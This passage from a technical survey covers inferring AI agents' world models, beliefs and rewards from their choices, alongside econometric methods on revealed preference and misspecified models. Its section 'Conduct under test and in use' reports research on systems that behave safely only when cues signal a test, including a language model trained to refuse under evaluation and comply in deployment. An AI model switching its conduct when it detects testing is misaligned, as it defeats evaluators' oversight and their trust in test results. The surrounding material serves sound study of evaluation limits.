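With nine attempts, a failure rate of 0.1 and a probability of 0.5, the new bound is 0.0625 + 0.031, or about 0.09. The main text calls n the depth of the goal, but according to the appendix, n attempts make a goal of depth 2n + 1, which is 19 here. At that depth, the bound from Richens and colleagues is 0.17 for a perfect agent and 0.18 for a failure rate of 0.1. However, the second term in the new bound doesn't shrink as n grows, so with the same failure rate and probability, the older bound becomes tighter after about 250 attempts.

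The certification procedure computes which transition probabilities are consistent with the agent's choices and the assumed failure rate, and certifies the transition only if the true probability is among them. The user must therefore already know the true probability, for example from a simulator or logged data. The procedure suits an auditor checking whether a robot understands a particular door. It is less useful for prediction, because it leaves out the transitions the agent is wrong about, and mistaken beliefs are a likely source of unexpected behaviour. An observer willing to assume the failure rate on these bets can use the formula without comparing the result to the true probability.

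Most transitions failed the test in Lu and colleagues' experiments, which again used 20 states and 5 actions, with agents that planned on models learned from 4,000 random steps. At a failure rate of 0.01, 26% of the tested transitions passed with n = 25 and 3.2% with n = 400. At a failure rate of 0.1, 46% and 25% passed, respectively. Lu and colleagues also built a 625-state maze with a key and a door at certified transitions. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but it often got stuck in loops when its task depended on a pen and paper at uncertified transitions.

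Another of their theorems concerns goals on which the agent does badly. Suppose that on some set of goals up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is less than 1 − γ times the best possible chance, s. For any δ smaller than γ, there is a wrong model of the environment in which the same policy has a failure rate of only δ. This model gets at least one transition probability wrong by more than

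(γ − δ) × s / ((2 − δ) × n).

If s is 0.8, γ is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and n is 9, the error is more than 0.019, and it could be much larger.

Suppose a robot keeps circling a corridor instead of going to the door. An observer who assumes it plans well will conclude that it has a false belief about where the corridor leads. But the robot may know the building perfectly and plan badly. Both explanations fit its behaviour, and they imply different choices on other tasks.

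### Random choices and hidden states

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) drops two of the original assumptions. The first is that the agent never chooses at random. An agent that chooses every bet by a fair coin toss always has at least half the best possible chance of success, so its failure rate is at most 0.5, but its choices contain no information. Recovery from randomised choices therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5. The agent then has to favour the better bet whenever the two bets' chances of success differ enough, and the observer looks for the point where its more frequent choice switches. To find that point, the observer must offer each choice many times or read the agent's choice probabilities directly.

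With n attempts, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P)L / n) + 2L / (3n) + 1/n, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) ).

For 25 attempts and a probability of 0.5, this gives a bound of 0.18 for an agent that never falls short and 0.22 for one with a failure rate of 0.25. The corresponding bounds for agents that don't randomise are 0.10 and 0.12.

The second assumption is that the agent always knows which state it is in. Cifuentes proves that the same bound holds without it, even if all states look identical to the agent. Such an agent can still carry out its bet because, with no time limit, it can wander at random until it happens to push the door often enough. Only the first choice, which arm to raise, requires knowledge, and to choose well the agent must know how often the door opens.

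The result depends on stating goals in terms of the true states, so the agent may complete a task without noticing. If the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, it may be able to achieve them perfectly without knowing the transition probabilities, and the observer cannot recover those probabilities. Cifuentes also suggests that the result might fail if slow solutions were penalized, since wandering at random would no longer be optimal.

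Cifuentes also simplifies the bets. In the formal language of the theorem, "at most 12 openings in 25 pushes" stands for about 17 million separate sequences of successes and failures. His bets need only two sequences each, such as the door opening three times in a row or failing to open once. If an optimal robot prefers the three openings, P³ is greater than 1 − P, so P is above 0.68. If it then prefers one failure to four openings in a row, P is below 0.725. As the sequences get longer, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n.

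### From a recovered model to a prediction

An error range on a transition probability produces a range for the expected utility of each action. Suppose the robot can deliver a parcel through the heavy door, which it may push only once, or by a lift that sometimes breaks down. Delivery has utility 1 and failure has utility 0. From bets on 25 attempts, the observer estimates that the robot gives the door a 0.70 probability of success and the lift 0.55, each with an error of at most 0.10. The robot's expected utility is then between 0.60 and 0.80 for the door and between 0.45 and 0.65 for the lift. These ranges overlap, so the observer cannot rule out either route.

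With 100 attempts and the same estimates, the errors are at most 0.05. The door is then worth at least 0.65 and the lift at most 0.60, so a robot that always picks the best action by its own model won't take the lift.

A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 might still choose the lift. It can choose any action worth at least 90% of the best one. The best is worth 0.65, so the threshold is 0.585, and the lift could be worth 0.60. The failure rate therefore weakens a prediction both by making the recovered model less precise and by allowing the agent to choose actions that are slightly worse than the best one under that model.

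Errors also compound over longer plans. If the robot had to pass through three such doors in a row, an error of up to 0.10 on each would put its chance of success between 0.6³ ≈ 0.22 and 0.8³ ≈ 0.51. But if two plans share a step, such as going through the same door, uncertainty about that step may not affect which plan is better, so the observer should again bound the preference gap directly.

An observer who can set any task could also set the delivery and watch which way the robot goes, so a recovered model is more useful for tasks that are too dangerous or too numerous to try. Richens and colleagues note that their theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Applying the recovered model to an untested task assumes that the agent is about as competent there as it was on the bets.

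### Causal knowledge beyond the table

A complete table of transition probabilities doesn't settle every causal question. Suppose the door's lock and a red light above the door always change together. Either the lock switches on the light or the light's circuit operates the lock, and the table can be the same in both cases. If an electrician disconnects the light, the door unlocks only in the second case. The robot can deliver parcels perfectly without knowing which is true, as long as nobody changes the wiring.

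Richens and colleagues use an abstract version of this example to argue that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. So even an exact table may not be enough to predict how an agent will respond to a shift like the second drug in the medical example, which changes blood pressure by a route other than the agent's actions.

According to Richens and colleagues' summary, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent must have learned a causal world model if it can adapt to a sufficiently large set of shifts. This result assumes that the agent performs well after many shifts, but an observer facing a new shift often doesn't know whether it does.

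Joseph Halpern and Evan Piermont's *Subjective Causality* (2024) belongs to the separate tradition of representation theorems. These theorems start from axioms of rational choice and show that an agent whose choices satisfy them behaves as if it were maximising expected utility under some world model. The agent doesn't have to succeed at anything, so the model may be false, which is acceptable for prediction. But the axioms are demanding, and Richens and colleagues object that most current AI systems violate those in the best-known theorem of this kind, Leonard Savage's. They add that an observer may be able to assign a world model and a utility function even to an agent that acts completely at random.

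## When the agent's beliefs, choices or goals differ from those assumed

The bounds for the medical AI assume that its beliefs about the treatments match the records exactly, that it always picks the treatment it thinks best, and that it wants the outcome the observer measures. Real systems probably violate all three assumptions to some degree, and Bellot and colleagues relax each one. If the AI may have mistaken beliefs or a different goal, more models are valid, so the preference gap between treatment 1 and treatment 0 can lie outside the original interval of −0.4 to 0.8. Allowing for imperfect choices doesn't change the set of valid models, but the observer needs a larger gap to rule out a treatment.

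### Beliefs that are slightly wrong

An agent is approximately grounded if, for every decision, the distribution it expects lies within some distance of the true one. The observer has to choose how to measure this distance and how much to allow. Bellot and colleagues give an example that uses total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and allows a distance of 0.1. If a treatment works for 40% of patients, the agent may then believe that it works for anywhere between 30% and 50%. For comparison, an agent that had tried each treatment on 100 patients and believed the frequencies it saw would typically be off by about 0.06.

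The lowest possible gap was found by generating random distributions near the recorded one, discarding those more than 0.1 away, and taking the smallest gap among the rest. This gap was −0.55 for treatment 1 over treatment 0, and −0.88 for treatment 0 over treatment 1.

We can find the exact values by hand. The original lower end of −0.4 was 0.4 + 0.2 − 1, where 0.4 is the share of patients with blood pressure 1 for whom treatment 1 succeeds, and 0.2 is the share with blood pressure 1 for whom treatment 0 fails. The AI can be wrong by 0.1 about each treatment, so the shares can fall to 0.3 and 0.1, and the gap to 0.3 + 0.1 − 1 = −0.6. For treatment 0 over treatment 1, the shares are 0.2 and 0. The 0.2 can fall to 0.1 but the zero can't fall, so the lowest gap is 0.1 + 0 − 1 = −0.9, which makes the upper end for treatment 1 over treatment 0 equal to 0.9. The exact interval is therefore −0.6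 to 0.9, compared with −0.55 to 0.88 from sampling.

The sampled interval is too narrow because random draws miss the extreme models, as they can with canonical models. A draw reaches −0.6 only if all the permitted error falls in one particular share for each treatment, which almost never happens by chance. The mistake is harmless here because both intervals include zero, but it is easy to avoid, since the exact minimisation is a small linear program.

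Errors of this size can matter even without the second drug. The two treatments work for 60% and 40% of the original patients, so an AI that is off by 10 percentage points on each could believe that each works for half of them. The observer then can't predict the AI's choice even in the environment where they collected the records.

Total variation also constrains an AI very little if the AI can tell patients apart. An AI could be completely wrong about a group that makes up 10% of patients and still be within 0.1 overall. To predict how the AI will treat that group, the observer needs a limit on the AI's errors within the group.

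### Indifference to small differences

An agent may not notice, or not care, that one action is slightly better than another. Bellot and colleagues represent this with a threshold λ. The observer can rule out a decision d* only if some alternative d satisfies

min Δ(d > d*) > λ.

In the earlier variation where 90% of patients already had blood pressure 1, the gap was at least 0.4, so the observer can rule out treatment 0 for any λ below 0.4. If the AI's beliefs may also be off by 0.1, the minimum gap drops to 0.2, and λ has to be below 0.2 for the observer to rule out treatment 0.

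The threshold also changes how different the two treatments must look in the records. With a share p of patients at blood pressure 1, and success rates s₁ and s₀ among them, the condition becomes

s₁ − s₀ > (1 − p + λ) / p.

When p is 0.9, a threshold of 0.1 doubles the required difference from 0.11 to 0.22.

The AI's settled behaviour gives some information about λ. A grounded AI believes that treatment 1 is better by 0.2 for the original patients. If it has finished exploring and still gives some of them treatment 0, its threshold must be at least 0.2. If it never gives them treatment 0, its threshold is probably lower, although an indifferent AI might also pick treatment 1 out of habit.

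A threshold doesn't cover an AI that follows rules. Developers might train a system never to take actions that count as harmful, whatever their expected utility. Such a system could refuse an action even if its expected utility were far higher than that of any alternative. Bellot and colleagues list this among the limitations of their framework.

### Proxy goals

Training may also give an AI a goal that only correlates with the intended one. In Bellot and colleagues' example, the observer records a biomarker of health, but the AI maximises its own internal measure of the patient's health. The observer knows only that, for every treatment and blood pressure, when the biomarker indicates health, the AI's measure does too with a probability of at least α.

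The lowest possible gap is then α times the share of patients who had blood pressure 1 and a successful outcome under the preferred treatment, minus 1. With α at 0.9, this gives 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64 for treatment 1 over treatment 0, and 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82 for treatment 0 over treatment 1. If α is 0, the proxy may be unrelated to the biomarker, and the gap can be anywhere from −1 to 1.

Most of the extra width at the lower end arises because the condition covers only successes, not because of the 10% disagreement. Even if α were 1, the lower end would be −0.6 instead of −0.4, because the AI might regard every failure as a success too, and the failures of treatment 0 would no longer count in favour of treatment 1. The lower end can never be above zero, whatever the records contain, because an AI that is satisfied with every outcome meets the condition and is indifferent between the treatments.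 An observer who assumes only this condition therefore can't rule out either treatment.

The observer can do better by assuming that the AI's measure also agrees with at least 90% of failures. The lower end is then 0.9 × (0.4 + 0.2) − 1 = −0.46. In the variation where 90% of patients already had blood pressure 1, it is 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.6) − 1 = 0.26, so the observer can rule out treatment 0.

| Assumption about the AI | Preference gap in the original example | Lowest gap if 90% already had blood pressure 1 |
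|---|---|---|
| Exact beliefs, intended goal | −0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Beliefs off by at most 0.1 | −0.6 to 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Proxy agrees with 90% of successes | −0.64 to 0.82 | −0.28 |
| Proxy agrees with 90% of successes and 90% of failures | −0.46 to 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Unrelated proxy | −1 to 1 | −1 |

The proxy has to agree with the biomarker only in the observed environment. The bounds allow any utility for patients whose blood pressure the second drug changes, so they hold even if the proxy and the biomarker disagree completely for those patients.

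A value for α is much harder to justify. The AI's proxy, its own measure of health, isn't in the records, so the observer can't check how often it agrees with the biomarker. Bellot and colleagues argue that the proxy and the biomarker will usually be related, because pursuing the proxy served the AI well in training. But an AI that liked giving treatment 1 would have done equally well in training, and its proxy would disagree with the biomarker whenever treatment 0 succeeded.

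### False assumptions and empty sets

Weak assumptions give wide intervals, which may be useless but aren't wrong. A false assumption is more dangerous because it can exclude the model the agent uses. For example, an observer who assumes the medical AI believes that no hidden cause affects both blood pressure and outcome will predict treatment 1. If the AI has learned the alternative model, it will choose treatment 0, and the records contain no sign that the observer's assumption is false.

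An empty identified set would reveal the error, but the set may become very small before it becomes empty.

Suppose the AI has worked in three hospitals and is moving to a fourth, where all patients take the second drug. The observer assumes that the AI expects treatment 1 to work equally well for all four groups of patients if they take that drug. The no-assumption bounds on its success rate are

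- hospital A: 0.40 to 0.70
- hospital B: 0.65 to 0.90
- hospital C: 0.75 to 1.00.

An observer with records from only A and B would conclude that the AI expects a success rate between 0.65 and 0.70. This interval is narrow because the ranges from the two hospitals barely overlap, so it is less precise than it looks. If the AI thinks that the new patients resemble those in hospital A, it might expect a rate of 0.45. The observer finds out that the assumption is false only after adding hospital C, which makes the set empty because no number is both below 0.70 and above 0.75.

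A wrong assumption can make the set of possible answers misleadingly small, which economists call spurious precision. It arises in moment inequality models, which require certain averages to lie above or below given values. Ponomareva and Tamer (2011) studied it in *Misspecification in moment inequality models*, and Molinari discusses the case of a regression whose outcome is known only to lie within a range. Suppose a survey records income in brackets, and a researcher assumes that average income rises with schooling in a straight line. A line fits if, at every level of schooling, it stays between the average lower end and the average upper end of the brackets. If the real relationship is curved, very few lines may fit, or none. The researcher can instead look for the lines that best approximate the possible incomes. Econometricians call these lines a pseudo-true set, and it always contains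 at least one line.

Leaving out some of the conditions gives an outer region, which is normally safe to use but doesn't solve the problem here. *Discordant Relaxations of Misspecified Models* (2020) shows that when the identified set is empty, two outer regions may not overlap, and an outer region can shrink to a single value unrelated to the truth. In the hospital example, an analyst who uses A and B reports 0.65 to 0.70, and one who uses B and C reports 0.75 to 0.90. Both results look informative, but they contradict each other. Anyone who uses an outer region because the sharp set is hard to compute should check whether the sharp set is empty.

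Andrews and Kwon (2024), in *Misspecified Moment Inequality Models*, find that statistical tests for false assumptions often fail to detect a false model, so passing one isn't good evidence that the model is right. Stoye (2020), in *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters*, considers a misleadingly small region arguably worse than an empty one. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2025), in *The purpose of an estimator is what it does*, describe misspecification as the norm in models that impose more conditions than they need to determine their unknowns.

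Much of the recent work replaces the empty set with a pseudo-true one. Andrews and Kwon loosen all the conditions by the smallest amount that lets some value satisfy them. In the hospital example, widening every interval by 0.025 at each end leaves the single value 0.725. Kaido and Molinari, in *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification*, choose the values whose predictions come closest to the distribution of the data. They acknowledge that readers may wonder how interesting such a set is, but reply that models are only approximations and that researchers often estimate pseudo-true sets anyway. This defence is weaker when the aim is to predict an agent, because an AI that expects a success rate of 0.45 will act on that number and not on 0.725, which is a compromise between the observer's assumptions.

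Masten and Poirier (2018), in *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models*, suggest reporting how much the assumptions must be relaxed. In the hospital example, the observer could let the new patients differ from those in each hospital by some margin. The smallest margins that leave at least one possible value are zero for B and add up to 0.05 for A and C. They call these minimal combinations of margins the falsification frontier. The values allowed by at least one combination on the frontier form the falsification adaptive set, which here runs from 0.70 to 0.75. This set shows how much the answer depends on which hospital the observer trusts more.

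Masten and Poirier stress that a model can pass every check and still be false. The intervals from all three hospitals might agree because their patients differ from the new ones in the same way. The frontier also doesn't show which assumption failed. Checks are still worth making, though. Masten and Poirier cite a 1989 comparison by James Heckman and Joseph Hotz, in which models that failed specification tests gave estimates much further from experimental results than models that passed did.

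An observer of the medical AI can make one such check. A grounded AI that maximises the recorded outcome must settle on treatment 1 for the original patients. If the AI settles on treatment 0, no valid model remains, and the observer knows that the AI's beliefs, choices or goal differ from those assumed.

### Conduct under test and in use

Observers often record a system's behaviour during testing, and the system may behave differently when it isn't being tested. A system that always follows the intended rules and one that follows them only in tests can produce exactly the same test results. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls this problem normative indistinguishability.

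His theorem assumes that the evaluator sees only a finite set of interactions, and that some of the systems that might be under test respond to cues correlated with testing, such as a standard opening instruction. It also assumes that at least two of the possible systems behave identically in all the tested interactions but differently elsewhere. No test of this kind can therefore tell those two apart.

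The proof depends almost entirely on the last assumption, since systems that behave identically in every test get the same results. It doesn't need the assumption about cues, but that assumption explains why more tests may not help. If every new test contains the same cue, a system that responds to it will pass them all. The system may just have learned to rely on a feature that happened to be present in every test, without intending to deceive anyone.

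Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a grid containing deadly lava tiles. In the tests, blue guardrails always surround the grid's bridge, but in use they appear only half the time. One agent avoids lava everywhere, while another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 test episodes, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

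Bellot and colleagues' theorem gives the same answer if we treat the cue as another variable, like blood pressure. If every record contains the cue, the preference gap after removing it can be anywhere from −1 to 1. Records from ordinary use would narrow this range, unlike more test records.

A limit on what the system can detect also narrows the range. Let I be the information that everything the system sees carries about whether it is in a test, measured in nats (units based on natural logarithms), with tests and real use equally likely. Santos-Grueiro shows that the probability of any action can differ between the two by at most

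√(2 × I).

Suppose tests differ from real use only in a yes-or-no cue that correctly indicates which is which 60% of the time. The cue carries about 0.02 nats of information, so the probability of any action differs between the two settings by at most 0.20. If the system takes a harmful action in 1% of test cases, it does so in at most 21% of real ones. A perfect cue carries 0.69 nats, which puts the limit above 1, so the bound rules out nothing. To use the bound, an evaluator has to know how well the system could tell tests from real use, including through cues that no human has noticed.

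### Evidence from trained systems

Santos-Grueiro also trained a language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to output a label for refusing a request when the opening instruction said the model was under evaluation, and a label for complying when it said the model was in deployment. After training on about 1,500 examples, the model chose the correct label every time on new requests with the same opening instructions as in training.

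However, when Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the model gave the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases (15.9%). In two thirds of cases, it gave no valid label. When the reworded instruction indicated deployment, the model complied once and refused 501 times. It had apparently learned to respond to particular wording and had no general ability to recognise a test.

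This experiment proves that such a model can exist, which is all Santos-Grueiro claims for it. He also argues that the result weakens the common objection that training favours simple behaviour and would therefore avoid this kind of switching. But the training data rewarded the switch directly, so although the model learned it easily, this is little evidence of how often ordinary training produces the same behaviour by accident.

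Measuring how well test results predict behaviour in actual use would require giving a system the same cases in both settings, without cues that reveal which is which, and comparing how often it takes each action. Santos-Grueiro suggests also using evidence from a model's internal activations, because these might differ between two systems even when their outputs are the same. He doesn't claim that current methods for reading activations are good enough to provide guarantees.

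Bellot and colleagues illustrate their bounds only with variations of the medical example, using probabilities they chose themselves, and don't test the bounds on a trained AI system. Experiments by Richens and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues used trained agents but tested whether an observer can recover transition probabilities, not whether these bounds correctly predict choices after a shift. A direct test would train a system in one environment, compute the set of possible actions from its records, apply an intervention, and check whether the system's choice falls within the set. The environment could have no feedback loops, which the framework excludes, and the records would have to be extensive, because the theorems assume unlimited data.

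## Predicting choices when preferences are unknown

In the medical example, the main uncertainty was about what the AI believed. With a shopper, the observer usually knows the relevant facts, such as prices and income, and assumes the shopper knows them too. But the observer doesn't know the shopper's tastes, and many different tastes could explain the same purchases.

### What a purchase rules out

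Samuelson's work on revealed preference assumes a rule now called the weak axiom. If a consumer buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another, they never buy the second bundle when they can afford the first.

Suppose coffee and tea each cost 1, and a consumer with 10 to spend buys 4 coffees and 6 teas. Coffee then rises to 2, tea stays at 1, and the consumer has 14 to spend. If they spend it all, they buy c coffees and 14 − 2c teas, where c can be anywhere from 0 to 7.

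The old bundle costs 2 × 4 + 6 = 14 at the new prices, so the consumer can still afford it. At the old prices, the new bundle would have cost c + (14 − 2c) = 14 − c. If c is more than 4, this is less than 10, so the consumer could have bought the new bundle before but chose the old one. Buying the new bundle now would violate the weak axiom. If c is below 4, the new bundle used to be too expensive, so the old choice doesn't rule it out. The identified set is therefore 0 to 4 coffees.

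The prediction depends on the consumer's income having risen enough to cover the old bundle. If their income were still 10, they could not afford that bundle, and the weak axiom would allow any affordable choice, from 0 to 5 coffees.

A second purchase can raise the lower end. Suppose that when coffee cost 3 and tea cost 1, the same consumer had 16 to spend and bought 2 coffees and 10 teas. This bundle also costs 14 at the new prices. A new bundle with c coffees would have cost 14 + c at the earlier prices, which is less than 16 if c is below 2. The weak axiom therefore excludes fewer than 2 coffees, and the identified set is now 2 to 4.

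With more than two goods, the observer also has to check chains of comparisons. A consumer who reveals that they prefer A to B, and B to C, should not then choose C when A is cheaper. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases fits some utility function exactly when, apart from ties, no such chain leads back to its start. Equivalently, there must be numbers uᵢ and positive numbers λᵢ such that, for every pair of purchases i and j,

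uⱼ ≤ uᵢ + λᵢ × (cost of bundle j at prices i − cost of bundle i at prices i).

Here uᵢ is the utility of purchase i and λᵢ is the value of a little extra money at the time. Finding such numbers is a linear programming problem. In 1982, Hal Varian turned this test into a way to predict purchases. The observer adds a hypothetical purchase at the new prices to the list and keeps it as a possibility if the longer list still passes the test.

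### Using purchases at other incomes

How much an observation narrows the set depends on the consumer's income at the time. If the consumer in the example had 8 to spend when both drinks cost 1, and bought 3 coffees and 5 teas, the weak axiom would exclude only purchases of 6 coffees or more. If they had 12 and bought 5 coffees and 7 teas, it would exclude nothing, because that bundle costs 17 at the new prices and they can't afford it. An income of 10 is the most informative because the bundle bought at that income is only just affordable at the new prices.

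Consumers rarely have the income at which their purchases would be most informative. *Best Nonparametric Bounds on Demand Responses* (Blundell, Browning and Crawford, 2008) therefore estimates how purchases change with income at each set of prices. An observer can then find what people buy at the most informative income, even if the consumer of interest had a different one. With consumer-level data covering a finite number of price changes, the method gives the tightest bounds on demand that revealed preference allows. These bounds can differ between richer and poorer consumers.

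Real purchases may also violate the revealed preference conditions, in which case the set of predicted choices is empty. Blundell and colleagues measure such violations by how much preferences would have to change to explain them. Predicting the next purchase then requires deciding whether it will follow the old preferences or the changed ones.

### Populations with varied tastes

Surveys often interview different people each year, so nobody appears at two sets of prices. This means the weak axiom can't be checked person by person, but it still limits how the population can respond. Kitamura and Stoye (2019), in *Nonparametric Counterfactuals in Random Utility Models*, derive these limits without restricting what people like or how tastes vary from person to person. They assume only that each person maximises some utility function and that every survey samples the same distribution of tastes.

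Their method sorts people into a finite list of types, like the response types for the route app. Suppose everyone has 10 to spend when coffee and tea each cost 1, and 14 when coffee costs 2 and tea still costs 1. The two budget lines cross at 4 coffees and 6 teas, so each line has a part with fewer than 4 coffees and a part with more. A person could choose either part at each set of prices, which gives four combinations. The weak axiom excludes the one in which a person buys fewer than 4 coffees at the old prices and more than 4 at the new ones.

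If 30% of people buy more than 4 coffees at the old prices, at most 30% can do so at the new ones. The share could be zero, because all of them might cut back. Average coffee consumption at the new prices is therefore between 0 and 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 7 = 4.9. The upper bound is sharp because 70% of people could buy just under 4 coffees while the other 30% buy only coffee.

If 20% of people in a survey also bought fewer than 2 coffees when coffee cost 3 and they had 16 to spend, then by the same reasoning, at most 20% will buy fewer than 2 at the new prices. The average is then at least 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so it lies between 1.6 and 4.9.

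With more budgets and goods, the analyst divides each budget wherever another one crosses it and lists every combination of parts that a utility maximiser could choose. A linear program over the shares of consumers who make each combination of choices then gives bounds on average demand, which Kitamura and Stoye prove are sharp. They also note that bounding demand at two new budgets jointly can give considerably tighter bounds than treating each budget separately.

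The approach also works for choices from a list of options. Suppose candidates A, B and C receive 40%, 35% and 25% of the vote, and C withdraws. If voters are sincere and their preferences don't change, A keeps 40% and may gain none, some or all of C's supporters. A's share against B is then between 40% and 65%, so either candidate could win. A poll on a contest between A and C would not narrow this interval, because it would show how B's supporters rank A and C, but not how C's supporters rank A and B.

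Some people may not have consistent rankings, and might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences* (2024) derives bounds that remain valid when people have such preferences. The paper also looks for further restrictions that narrow these bounds.

### Agents who plan ahead

A firm deciding whether to enter a market considers future profits as well as current ones. Economists represent such decisions with dynamic discrete choice models, in which an agent picks an action each period to maximise current and future payoffs. A payoff one period ahead counts for a fraction β of its value. The payoff from each action depends on the state of the market, plus a random term that only the agent sees.

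The analyst can estimate how often agents choose each action in each state, and how each action affects the next state. With K actions and X states, there are K × X unknown payoffs but only (K − 1) × X independent choice frequencies. X of the payoffs therefore remain free, however much data there is.

*Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a firm that pays 5 to enter the market, pays a fixed cost of 0.5 in each period it is active, and recovers a scrap value of 4.5 when it leaves. With a discount factor β of 0.9, raising the entry cost by 1 doesn't change the firm's behaviour if the scrap value also rises by 1 and the fixed cost falls by 0.1 per period. The firm gets the extra 1 back when it leaves, and the lower fixed cost compensates it for the wait.

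The firm's choices are therefore the same in each of these cases:

| Model | Entry cost | Fixed cost | Scrap value | Value of a 20% entry subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Fixed cost assumed to be zero | 10 | 0 | 9.5 | 2 |
| Scrap value assumed to be zero | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.1 |

Researchers often set the fixed cost or the scrap value to zero because they have no data on it. They can't detect the mistake from past choices, but the predicted effect of a subsidy that covers 20% of the entry cost depends on which one they set to zero.

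### Unique predictions from uncertain preferences

Suppose the government instead pays every entrant a fixed amount of 1. The three models then make the same prediction, because they still differ only by a refundable deposit. The observer can predict the firm's response exactly without knowing its costs.

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, work out in general when predicted behaviour is unique. Earlier research had shown that it is unique when a policy adds known amounts to payoffs. They show that it is also unique when a policy removes an action, since the models still agree about the remaining ones. Percentage changes in payoffs give unique predictions only under restrictive conditions, which the analyst has to check in the data.

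Predictions are generally not unique when a policy changes how one state leads to the next. For example, a new law might create a risk that an active firm loses its licence and leaves with nothing. A firm with a large deposit would have more to lose than one with a small deposit, so models that fitted the old data equally well but assume different deposits now predict different behaviour. Even when behaviour is point identified, the effect on the agent's welfare may not be.

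Paul Scott's 2013 model used US data to study how landowners choose between crops and other uses, and set some unknown switching costs to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated these costs from land resale prices and rejected Scott's assumption. The models with and without this assumption predicted the same long-run response of land use to crop returns. However, they predicted opposite changes in land use if replanting costs rose, as they might under a fertiliser tax.

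When the prediction isn't unique, the analyst can compute bounds on it. The 2026 paper on firm entry does this for the long-run probability that a firm is active. Its mildest assumptions are that a firm outside the market earns nothing, that profits before fixed costs are known, and that entry costs and fixed costs aren't negative. Under these assumptions, the 20% subsidy changes the probability by between −0.1235 and 0. The true change is −0.0638. The subsidy reduces activity because a firm that can re-enter cheaply is more willing to leave.

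Adding several assumptions, most importantly that the entry cost is at least one period's profit, narrows the interval to between −0.1235 and −0.0341. Both ends are negative, so the analyst then knows that the firm will be active less often. Also assuming that the scrap value doesn't vary with market conditions excludes many combinations of costs, but most of these gave predictions inside the interval, so the interval hardly changes and its upper end moves only to −0.0421.

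Kalouptsidi and colleagues applied the same method to real export decisions, where an earlier study had found that subsidies on export revenue gave the highest net return and subsidies on the cost of starting to export gave the lowest. Their results confirm this ranking under weaker assumptions, but only if scrap values are the same in all market conditions. If scrap values vary, subsidies for starting to export could give the highest net return.

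### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Computer scientists face a similar problem when they want a machine to pursue goals that are hard to write down. Inverse reinforcement learning algorithms search for a reward function that would explain an agent's observed behaviour. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each step. These algorithms usually assume that the agent's beliefs about the environment are correct, whereas the algorithms in the section on world models set the agent's goals and recovered its beliefs.

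Many reward functions explain the same behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) describe this ambiguity by treating a data source as a function f that turns a reward function into observations. The source could be expert demonstrations or a person's comparisons between pairs of behaviours. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ belong to the same group if f(R₁) = f(R₂), because even unlimited data from that source can't distinguish them.

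The intended use of the reward function also sorts reward functions into groups. Let g(R) be the answer someone wants to compute from reward function R, such as the best behaviour in a new environment. The data are sufficient if, for all reward functions,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

All reward functions that fit the same data must agree on the new task, but they can differ in other ways. For instance, multiplying every reward by 2 never changes which behaviour is best, so an observer who only wants to predict the best behaviour can ignore that ambiguity.

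The refundable deposit appears here too, under the name potential shaping. A reward function can give an agent a bonus for entering a state and take it back, adjusted for discounting, when the agent leaves. If Φ(s) is the amount attached to state s and γ is the discount factor, called β in the firm example, the reward for moving from s to s′ changes by

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This never changes which behaviour is best, even in a new environment. But Skalse and colleagues identify other changes that are harmless only while the environment stays the same. If an action can lead to either of two states, we may be able to infer only the action's average reward from the data, so the reward for one state could be higher if the reward for the other is lower. And if a step never happens in the observed environment, its reward could be anything.

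### When an action leads somewhere new

An operator steers a delivery robot by remote control. In every recorded case, the operator chose the goods lift, which went to the storeroom, over the ramp, which went to the lobby. After building work, the lift goes to the roof terrace instead. Will the operator still choose it?

The records show that the operator values reaching the storeroom by lift at least as much as reaching the lobby by ramp, but not how much the operator values reaching the terrace by lift, because that step never happened. Valid reward functions can rank the terrace as either the best or the worst place in the building, so the observer can't rule out either choice, however many deliveries the operator has made.

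Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and other evidence shows that reaching the lobby is worth 0.4. The preference gap between the lift and the ramp then lies between −0.4 and 0.6. In the original building, the same ambiguity was harmless because no route led from the lift to the terrace.

The operator's earlier choices about the stairs, which the robot can also take to the terrace, could narrow this interval, but only if the observer assumes that the reward depends on the destination alone. Skalse and colleagues allow a reward to depend on the starting state, the action and the next state, so arriving by lift might be worth more or less than arriving by stairs.

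### Wrong assumptions about rationality and patience

Inferring preferences from behaviour requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. An agent that always takes the best action under a reward function behaves exactly like one that always takes the worst action under the negative of that function. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann used examples like this in 2018 to argue that an observer can't separate an agent's preferences from its way of planning using behaviour alone.

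More ordinary mistakes can also lead to wrong predictions. A common model, called Boltzmann rationality, assumes that an agent chooses better actions more often but not always. With two actions A and B, it gives

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = k × (value of A − value of B),

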